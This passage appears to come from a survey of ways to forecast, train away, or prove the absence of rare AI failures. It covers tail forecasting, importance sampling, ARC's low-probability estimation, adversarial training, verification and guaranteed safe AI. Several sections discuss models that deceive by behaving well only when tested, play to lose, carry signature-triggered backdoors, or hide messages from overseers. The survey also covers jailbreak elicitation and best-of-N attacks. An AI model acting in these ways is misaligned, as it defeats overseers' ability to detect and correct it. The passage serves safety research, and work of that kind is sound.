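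Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that a line through the scores of a small test set correctly predicts the highest scores in a larger one. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, the fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

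The method needs safeguards because a model can become more predictable by becoming less safe. When the researchers trained without a rule against raising the risk and without reshuffling the test sets, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Training on a risk score can also make the score a less reliable measure of risk. In this game, the score covered only the first word of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training.

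### Making rare failures easier to sample

Other researchers try to observe the failures themselves with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily, and sample from this unsafe version. They then weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight over all samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's elicitation probability. With 500 samples, the method can measure probabilities of about one in 10,000, and it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting harmful answers from the original model.

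This replaces the fixed sentence with a judgement of the whole reply, and it shows that testing one reply per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes answer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely reply. With 10,000 random replies to each request, it answered 74% of them at least once. Innocent rewording of one request raised the estimated probability of an answer from about one in 8 million to 28%, so a test set with one wording per request could easily miss the riskiest version.

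Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded requests (the test set) to predict the highest risk among the other 70% (the deployment set), with good results. This task was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set and a random split would put versions of the same request in both.

Importance sampling can also produce badly wrong estimates without any warning. If the unsafe version seldom produces a kind of failure that the original model does produce, the sample will probably omit it and the estimate will be too low. If the sample does include one such failure, its enormous weight can dominate the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

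*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to inputs, concentrating on the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. It measures error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%, but these rates are still at least 100,000 times higher than one in a billion.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events in stages, for models that outsiders can reach only through text. The method draws random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, generates variations of them whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeats. The probability of the final event is the product of the probabilities at each stage, so four stages that each keep the most extreme tenth reach an event with probability one in 10,000. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude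 Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. But the behaviour it measured in those two models was excessively long output, and the prompts were artificial strings of tokens. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

An attacker can also try the same harmful request many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request's chance of success per attempt as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It fits the curve to a few attempts per request, then predicts what share of requests will succeed within N attempts. The curve has to be accurate near zero, where a small sample contains little information.

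### Forecasts for agents

Forecasting is harder for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. A single pass through the network no longer gives the probability of a failure, and each sample may require hundreds of actions. Methods that reduce the sampling needed can introduce errors. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* examines two ways to estimate how often an agent completes a task it rarely manages. One divides the task into milestones, and the other uses human guidance. Both gave less variable estimates than counting successes, but both tended to underestimate the success rate, which understates the risk if the task is dangerous.

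Schwarzer and Niekum believe they were the first to use the tail line outside language models. Their agent crossed a grid while avoiding traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts had many traps. A test of 96 layouts usually contained none of these, so the forecast was too low. Their fine-tuning reduced the squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training for better performance did about as well. A simple correction to the forecasts afterwards increased the reduction to 52-fold for their fine-tuning and 26-fold for ordinary training. The environment was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the agent's risk exactly, which nobody can do for an agent working on real software.

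For such agents, the best evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm they wanted to forecast, so another model imitated the tools' responses. It had a copy of the code, the record of the original session, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge, shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own old sessions in this simulation, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the originals. These rates come from counting, so the rule of three still applies. Even if a given failure had appeared in none of the 120,000 sessions, the 95% upper bound on its probability would have been one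 in 40,000.

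## The view that rare failures can be deduced from a network's internal structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. It calls this problem low probability estimation and hopes to solve it by analysing the network's weights.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose the catastrophe detector returns 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. A tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one catastrophe, but if they knew the structure, they could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about a million inputs each, and multiply them.

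Three million inputs are a bare minimum. A million inputs have a 37% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million condition, so there is a 75% chance that at least one of the three counts is zero, which makes the estimate zero. With 100 million inputs per condition, the typical error falls to about 17%, and the test still needs about three billion times fewer inputs than waiting for a catastrophe.

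The estimate depends far more on the assumption that the conditions are independent than on the counts. If a shared mechanism makes all three conditions hold together on one input in a billion, the true probability is about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. But each condition's own probability rises by only 0.1%, which even the larger test could not detect. The tester therefore needs some other reason to believe that no shared mechanism exists, and the centre proposes looking for that reason inside the network.

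*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a network in which three neurons each check a different detail of a document. The network misbehaves only if all three fire. People may be unable to write a document that satisfies all three checks. An algorithm that analysed the weights could still find the combination and estimate its probability.

### Independence as a starting assumption

The programme grew out of earlier work on informal reasoning in mathematics. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studied how mathematicians often guess an answer they cannot prove by treating two quantities as independent unless there is an argument to the contrary.

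Suppose a circuit computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) on three random bits. Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so the rule gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. The estimate is too low because both brackets use x₂, which gives them a covariance of 1/16. Adding this covariance corrects the estimate to 1/8. In the centre's terms, the observation that the brackets share a bit is an explanation, and a good estimator should be able to use it.

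Christiano and colleagues left open whether any estimator could accept all the valid arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised the estimate.

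### Passing a distribution through the layers

The Alignment Research Center applies these ideas to a network by treating the model and the catastrophe detector as one larger network. An algorithm starts with the distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of each layer's activations (the numbers its units produce) in turn. When it reaches the detector's output, it estimates the probability that this output is 1.

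In the version called covariance propagation, the approximate distribution is always a normal distribution in many dimensions, so the algorithm only has to store the mean of each unit and the covariance of each pair. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, a mean vector μ becomes Wμ and a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step is exact. The non-linear function is harder to handle. In many networks it is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

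Take a single ReLU unit whose input z has a standard normal distribution:

- The mean output is E[max(z, 0)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.
- The mean squared output is 1/2, because the unit keeps exactly half of the distribution of z² and E[z²] = 1.
- The variance is therefore 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.

Now take two such units whose inputs have correlation ρ. A series that Wu and colleagues use for this step gives the covariance of the outputs as

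ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + smaller terms

which is about 0.145 for ρ = 0.5. If a unit in the next layer adds the two outputs, its input has a mean of 2 × 0.399 ≈ 0.798 and a variance of 2 × 0.341 + 2 × 0.145 ≈ 0.972. An algorithm that ignored the covariance would have put the variance at only 0.682.

The algorithm has the correct mean and variance here, but it wrongly assumes that the sum is normally distributed. Under that assumption, the probability that the sum exceeds 4 is about 0.058%. The true probability is about 1.05%, roughly 18 times as high. The normal approximation is more accurate for a unit that adds up many weakly related inputs, as in a wide network. Wu and colleagues also reduce the error by tracking further statistics, called cumulants, that measure how far a distribution departs from the normal one.

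The Alignment Research Center thinks that layer-by-layer modelling has two more fundamental flaws. The first is that it doesn't keep track of how the network computed each number. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated function h(x) that is 1 on half of all inputs and looks random. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. The network always outputs 1, but an algorithm that doesn't track how h(x) was computed will model the two results as independent coin flips and estimate an average output of 0.5. To get the right answer, it would have to detect that both layers perform the same computation.

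The other flaw concerns combinations of activations that no input could produce. If the approximate distribution includes them, a network that checks its own activations for consistency will wrongly appear to fail some checks. If the distribution excludes them, it must correspond to some real distribution of inputs, and the estimate can be above zero only if a catastrophic input exists. Suppose there are N possible inputs and an even chance that exactly one is catastrophic, but finding out would take too much computation. A sensible estimate is 1/(2N), which the method could not reliably give. The centre suggests working directly with summary statistics, such as means and covariances, even if no real distribution has exactly those values.

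### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. It is a conjecture about a network M with weights θ, where M may include the catastrophe detector. M takes a context c and a random input x, and the task is to estimate its average output over x for a given c.

According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of the number of weights. For every tolerance ε above zero, the estimator must meet three conditions:

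- Runtime: G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- Error: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].
- Method: G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the error condition is the expected squared error of an estimate made by sampling 1/ε² runs. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs and must be at least as accurate as an estimate from 10,000 samples.

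The context prevents cheating. Without it, the explanation could simply be the network's average output. The context is drawn at random after the explanation is fixed, so cheating would require a separate answer for every context, and there are too many contexts to list.

The centre defends the principle by arguing that any average reflects some structure and some leftover randomness. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a naive calculation predicts 50%. A tester would need about 10,000 samples to detect the difference. If an explanation shows that only the first 10 bits matter, an estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. With time to check just half of the combinations, it would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle requires estimators to match sampling but not to beat it.

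Matching the accuracy of random sampling is of little use for rare events. If a failure has probability p, sampling with N runs has an expected squared error of about p/N, while an estimate of zero has a squared error of p². Zero is therefore more accurate whenever p is below 1/N. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an independent introduction to the principle, calls this zero estimate the "lazy estimator". For a one-in-a-billion failure and a million runs, the principle allows a typical error 32 times as large as the probability. The centre expects its estimators to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure than the hardest cases. The estimators' value for safety depends on that expectation, which is a stronger claim than the principle.

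The principle is also an average-case claim. Its error condition averages over random contexts, so an estimator could satisfy it and still be badly wrong in a rare context. The centre does not ask for accuracy in every context because a context could contain any computer program, and an explanation written beforehand could not explain them all.

### What counts as mechanistic

The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, gives the working rule that an estimator should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to every part of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons fire together on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator may not extrapolate that they generally do. According to Hilton, the estimator has to identify the actual reason a result should carry over from one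 example to another before generalising it.

The June 2026 post illustrates the rule with prime factors. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate its average over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. A sampling estimate adds up λ for m random numbers and divides the total by m. A mechanistic estimate can start from the assumption that the values behave like independent coin flips, which gives an average of zero. Under that assumption, checking m numbers gives information only about those numbers, so the mechanistic estimate divides the same total by 2³⁰ instead of m.

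If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 above or below zero, so the mechanistic estimate is wrong by about that much. A sampling estimate from 1,000 numbers typically has an error of about 0.03, a thousand times larger. The post describes the assumption that the values are uncorrelated as unproved, but as a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers later proved the hypothesis, with the help of AI, in November 2026. The hypothesis does not make the values independent in every respect, but it implies that their total grows hardly faster than a total of coin flips, which is enough for this estimate.

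The rule makes sense for a model that may be deceptive, since such a model may behave well only because it is being tested. But it can also produce false reassurance. Suppose an estimator's only explanation suggests that a network with n input bits outputs 0 on average, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs then checked. The Alignment Research Center holds that a mechanistic estimator should give an estimate of 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero for large n, while a sampling estimator would give 1. If 1 stands for a catastrophe, the mechanistic estimate would be almost no risk even after 100 catastrophes in a row. The centre believes that a short explanation would exist if the network really did always output 1, but the estimator cannot compensate if nobody has supplied that explanation.

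The Alignment Research Center makes an exception for facts about the input data, which it accepts have to be measured. Analysing a model cannot reveal how often people ask for homework help, for example. In the simplest case, researchers might know that the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known variance but an unknown mean. They would estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the network's average output from its internal structure. The Center considers this use of sampling safe because training has shaped the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing comparable has shaped the outside world. This reasoning fails if an attacker has planted examples in the data.

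### Explanations that nobody can read

Most interpretability research aims to help people understand a network. The Alignment Research Center expects most of the structure in a large network to be too complicated for people to understand. Its explanations would be written in a formal language, and an algorithm would use them to produce estimates. They could be as long as the list of weights and just as incomprehensible to a person.

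In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, which announced his return to lead the centre, Christiano (2026) argues that a good explanation of a chess network should let us predict how often it beats another program from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. The output would never include a sentence such as "the model is not trying to win". But if the network sometimes played to lose, the estimated probability of a win should fall in those games. Similarly, overseers could estimate the probability that an investigation of an incident would find something terribly wrong, and watch for a sudden rise.

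This lets researchers judge an explanation objectively, by the accuracy of the estimates it supports. But nobody can read the explanation to look for mistakes, and the centre does not require the estimator to be able to verify it either. Confidence in the result therefore has to come from confidence in the process that produced it.

### Why the centre wants to watch training

The basic principle is only that a good explanation exists. A stronger version, which the Alignment Research Center calls "train and explain", is that a program can find it. A training algorithm starts from a random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, and produces a network. An explaining algorithm receives the same seed, follows the training, and produces the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining took as long as training, the total computation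 would double, which the centre considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

The error condition in this version averages over seeds as well as contexts, so it would allow a large error on an unusual training run.

The finished weights may not be enough for deducing rare failures, because cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that a reader can learn nothing from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. During training, however, the network's structure develops one step at a time. The Alignment Research Center argues that a computationally feasible process can have the information needed, since training is such a process and it selected the weights. A second process that observes every training step could collect the same information.

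The Alignment Research Center can describe what the explanation would contain in one simple case, a network with a single, very wide hidden layer in which gradient descent trains only the weights after that layer. The explanation lists the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates what the network computes before its final non-linear function. The centre believes a program could learn these coefficients alongside the training. The estimator then has to combine them in an infinite sum. When the centre described this work in 2025, it could approximate the sum by brute force only for a hidden layer vastly wider than the input, and was looking for a more efficient method.

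Progress on the general problem has been slow. In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center said it did not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into a useful explanation. It called continued failure on simple examples a "huge red flag". Wu and colleagues, whose estimator for random networks needs no such explanation, list trained networks as an open problem.

There is also a practical obstacle. David Matolcsi, who worked on the programme from October 2023 to January 2025, points out that a company may build its next model on top of an existing one. If nobody had followed the original training, the company might have to start from scratch.

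### Christiano's two bets

Christiano thinks the plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, an idea the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. For example, a simple analysis might predict that a search algorithm will succeed 1% of the time when it actually succeeds 99% of the time. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case people have eventually found an analysis that agrees with the result. He believes neural networks are only more complex than other systems, though they look like an exception because nobody can calculate from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve a simple kind of mathematics problem. He thinks the first bet is "very likely" to be right.

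The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. People have discovered and explained thousands of mathematical phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, so perhaps it can also find the explanations. Christiano puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50".

He gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include explaining models trained on real-world data and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. He presents the work as a backup plan. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that the centre's work over the next few years could reduce the overall risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20%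 to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

Matolcsi doubts even the first bet. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. The centre therefore had to believe either that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed a simple explanation.

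The historical argument for the second bet is also weaker than it looks, because a phenomenon that someone has explained is more likely to appear in a textbook than one that everybody gave up on. Explanations have also sometimes come long after discoveries, and a developer needs the explanation by the time the model is ready to deploy.

### The dispute over facts that have no explanation

Matolcsi's main objection is about facts that a model picks up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because that name usually came next in its training text. The full reason is in American political history, which no analysis of the weights could recover, so anyone explaining the model has to accept the pattern as a brute fact. But if they may also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, the explanation is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi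 saw no principled way to decide which patterns to accept as brute facts.

Matolcsi also worried about how an automated search would divide its effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better, so a search that rewarded better explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's physics before it reached anything relevant to deception. He thought the full plan had about zero chance of working, but that the research might produce some useful technique.

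Hilton, the centre's vice president of research, at first replied that the full plan was not the best reason to do the work. He thought a formal theory of explanation that clearly applied to neural networks would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network would be. After further discussion he conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the problem of brute facts, because any model that matters will have learned from real-world data. He still expected the problem to become more concrete once researchers had a working theory of explanation for purely formal systems, but agreed it was worth working on both in parallel to some extent.

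Another defender argued that gradient descent already determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives from something more general, and that a search for explanations run in parallel could follow the same division. A sceptic replied that in training this division depends on what improves the model's performance, whereas the search would also have to explain scheming even when it didn't improve performance, without trying to explain everything else that didn't.

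Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026. The centre no longer accepts any brute facts about purely computational systems. It once thought it might have to treat the value of a queen in chess as one, but now expects to be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a particular program's chance of winning against a particular opponent. It allows brute facts only about data from an unknown source, and the search should prefer simple ones, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should look for simpler facts from which to derive it.

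He also thinks the problem of dividing effort has mostly gone away. The explanation only has to cover the structure the model learned, and the estimator can handle unstructured detail by using more computation on each question. The problem remains for the data, because someone still has to decide which facts about the world to include.

This is a good answer for a system such as AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without outside data. In principle, everything about it follows from a short program and a random seed. The answer is less convincing for a language model, where it is much harder to separate what the data contain from what the network computes from them. Christiano believes the centre could test its approach to that problem soon after it learns to explain networks in purely computational settings. But he told a reader who asked about the centre's plans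 that it could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that doing so for AlgZoo, a collection of very small models trained on algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone.

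## The view that failures should be excluded by training, design or proof

Some researchers want to guard against a neural network's failures without needing a theory of how the network normally behaves. They would train a failure away, design the surrounding system so that the failure does no harm, or prove that it cannot happen. Similarly, an electrician can fit a fuse without a theory of appliances, because the fuse cuts off a dangerous current whichever appliance caused it.

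In 2018 Paul Christiano listed three techniques for improving a model's worst-case behaviour: adversarial training, verification, and transparency, which means looking inside the model to see when it might fail. He thought all three were much more likely to work if the overseer was considerably smarter than the model. He mainly hoped to rule out malign failures, which take intelligence. Gradient descent can make part of a network intelligent only if that part is used on the training data. Christiano therefore reasoned that a malign failure must use parts of the network that also ran in training, though under different conditions. Researchers could then look for it in the network's activity on training data, without considering every possible input. The argument does not help with benign failures, because a network can respond incompetently to a strange input without using any intelligent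 parts.

### Training against an adversary

Ordinary training tries to minimise the expected loss over the input distribution. Adversarial training is a game between two players, in which an adversary chooses the input and the developer chooses the weights θ:

minimise over θ: max over x in S of ℓ(x, M_θ(x))

Here S is the set of inputs the adversary may choose. The input distribution does not appear in the formula, so a failure counts in full however unlikely its trigger. Nobody can calculate this maximum for a large language model, so in practice the adversary is a red team of people, programs or other models, and the developers retrain the model on the failures the team finds.

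Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their system wrote the next sentence of a story, and any sentence that described an injury to a character counted as a catastrophe. One language model wrote candidate sentences, and a smaller one, the classifier, scored how likely each was to describe an injury. The system discarded every sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This also removed about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but readers noticed almost no loss of quality.

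The team trained the classifier on three kinds of attack in turn. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that it missed, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors then used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After this training, the time contractors took to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

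Ordinary testing did not reveal this improvement. Of 100,033 new story excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and the final classifier and the one without adversarial training each missed two of these. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true miss rate of about 1 in 390. The failures that contractors found in the final classifier were milder than before, and one only implied that a character's father had died. But the researchers, who searched in different ways, still found sentences with direct injuries that it missed.

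An adversary that finds nothing may have searched too little or in the wrong way. Christiano gave the example of a model whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would reveal 24 failures, and a thousand times as much searching would reveal ten more. If failures were spaced like this, removing only one would double the time needed to find the next, and Redwood's improvement was also a doubling of search time. The users of a popular product do far more searching than its testers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had been tested for months beforehand.

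Newer training results have the same limit. In 2026, Schwarzer and Niekum's fine-tuned model leaked no passwords in 8,064 replies, but by the rule of three, its true leak rate could still be as high as 3.7 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

### An adversary inside the network

Some failures are ones that no practical search over inputs can find. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads a message with an attacker's valid digital signature. An adversary searching for failures cannot forge the signature, so it never triggers the misbehaviour. But the model has to check internally whether the signature is valid, and an adversary that could alter the result of that check would expose the misbehaviour without a valid signature.

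Relaxed adversarial training gives the adversary this power. In one version, latent adversarial training, it may add a vector δ of limited length to the activations of a chosen layer:

minimise over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x, M_θ(x, δ))]

The expectation is over ordinary training inputs x. The adversary does not need to find an input that would produce the altered activations, so training can cover failures whose triggers nobody can construct.

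It is difficult to choose ε, the limit on the adversary's changes. Ideally the adversary could produce every failure that might arise naturally, and no others. If ε is too small, the adversary will miss some of these failures, but if it is too large, the adversary can make any model fail, for instance by setting the activations that lead directly to a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues' unsafe models show how effective such changes are, but the original model would have given many of the same harmful answers with only a tiny probability. A developer who trained against all such failures might spend most of the effort on states the model never enters.

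Interpretability tools could direct the adversary to the relevant activations, but Christiano warned against relying on them over repeated rounds of training. Each round removes failures that people can recognise and may leave those they can't. He thought that if the tools revealed one potential catastrophe, developers who were unsure of their methods should treat it as a near miss and rethink the project.

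### Bounds on a small network

Verification means proving that no bad input exists, rather than searching for one. For a ReLU network f, a typical certificate proves that f(x) ≤ c for every x in a stated set S. In image recognition, S might contain every picture whose pixels each differ by at most 1% from those of a given photo, and the certificate would prove that they all get the same label.

The simplest method calculates a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

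- h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)
- h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose y is a force that must never exceed 3. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound takes only a few additions to compute and covers infinitely many inputs, but it does not prove that y never exceeds 3.

The real maximum of y is 2. The bound is too high because the method doesn't account for both neurons using the same x₂, which must be 1 for h₁ to reach 2 and −1 for h₂ to reach 2. The Alignment Research Center's simplest estimates lose the same kind of information by ignoring covariance, but they can be too high or too low, while a bound of this kind can never be too low.

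A verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, then h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 1, so y is at most 3. If x₂ is between −1 and 0, the two limits swap and y is again at most 3. The two cases prove the claim. Splitting the range of x₂ into 20 equal slices would lower the bound to 2.1, but 20 slices for each of ten inputs would make about ten trillion cases. Better verifiers track linear relations between neurons and split by whether a neuron is on or off. Even so, each additional undecided neuron can double the number of cases.

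### What verifiers can handle

Such tools are far from able to verify large language models. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion weights is much too large. He adds that a proof about exact real numbers may not apply to a computer's rounded arithmetic. Researchers have looked for certificates that need less computation. One method, randomised smoothing, adds noise to the input and certifies the most common answer. Another, compact proofs, uses an account of a network's mechanism to shorten the proof.

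A proof about a small component can cover far more cases than any test. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) examines small attention blocks, which combine information from different parts of a text. The researchers trained them with three language models to answer yes-or-no questions about people by linking chains of statements. The block learned the task in 23 training runs, and for all 23 the researchers proved that it never answers yes when the right answer is no, and that it answers correctly for any number of statements, provided the statements do not form a cycle and the question is about two different people. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has confirmed the argument for nine of the 23.

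Another block from the same experiments passed 3,000 random tests but failed the proof. It reached the right answers when left to run until it settled, as it was in every test, but for chains of four or more statements this took longer than the system allowed. The proofs, however, cover only what happens after the block receives its bits. The researchers could only measure how reliably the language model turns a text into the right bits.

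Christiano thought developers might be able to verify a large model if they trained it to be easy to verify and tried to prove only a simple property that it satisfied by a wide margin. He worried at least as much about specification, the problem of stating what to prove. A proof that an image's label stays the same under small changes to the image does not show that the label is right, and there is no obvious way to write "never give harmful advice" as a formula. One of his suggestions was to use a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification and prove that the fast model never does anything the slow one would classify as catastrophic. Developers would still need a slow model that they could trust on every input.

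### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", is the most ambitious attempt to deal with these problems. It has three parts, each of which developers could build to different standards:

| Part | Purpose | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what an AI's output will do in the world | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to follow from the laws of physics |
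| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | A rule in plain language that another AI interprets | A formal rule covering everything people might want |
| Verifier | Establishes whether the effects meet the specification | A standard set of tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The verifier can examine each proposed action before the AI carries it out. This check doesn't depend on how developers trained the network that proposed the action, or on whether anyone understands that network. A proved upper limit on the probability of harm would also count as a guarantee, even if that limit is above zero.

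Any such guarantee is relative to the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and 100,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90%. To limit the risk to one in a billion over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in a trillion. Even a flawless proof of safety in the model does not establish the value of ε, which has to be justified separately.

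Good design can reduce what the proof has to cover. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, describes one such design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A capable but untrusted controller runs the system, with a simple, trusted controller as a backup. The verifier only checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next two steps. If not, the backup takes over immediately. The verifier therefore never has to prove that the untrusted controller is safe in general. Other protocols for supervising untrusted models also assume that the model may be malign, and they limit the damage it could do.

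Ammann also considers an AI that hides messages or plans in its answers. The verifier could require a proof that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or withhold it, which leaves it at most one bit of influence.

### Objections to the world model

Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 ruled out certain faults in the code, but not a faulty transistor or bad weather. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

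Dickson thinks that proofs about biology are even less feasible. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A commenter replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested something much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is a far easier specification, but it would not stop someone from making a dangerous pathogen that it left out.

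Ammann answers that a world model can be useful without being exact. It has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that could not. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof that a pipe will not melt. Human behaviour is much harder to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows a range of actions and a proof that covers each of them.

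This works well for pipes, but for people the range of behavior the model allows may have to be very wide. If the model allows a reader to do anything with a chatbot's answer, almost no answer can be proved harmless. If the model rules out some actions, someone has to show that no reader will ever take them. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and her general account does not settle the question.

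Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that the model matches reality. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He also thought that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if there were a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, so monitoring makes sense as a check on the model's assumptions, provided it detects a false assumption before harm is done.

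Learning the world model from data would save work, but a model that predicts well on average can still be wrong about a rare catastrophe. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews the literature and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn, alongside the predictive model, a simplified symbolic one that formal tools can analyse. It cites early results in which researchers could measure the error that the simplification introduced, but the full combination is still a proposal.

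### Progress since 2024

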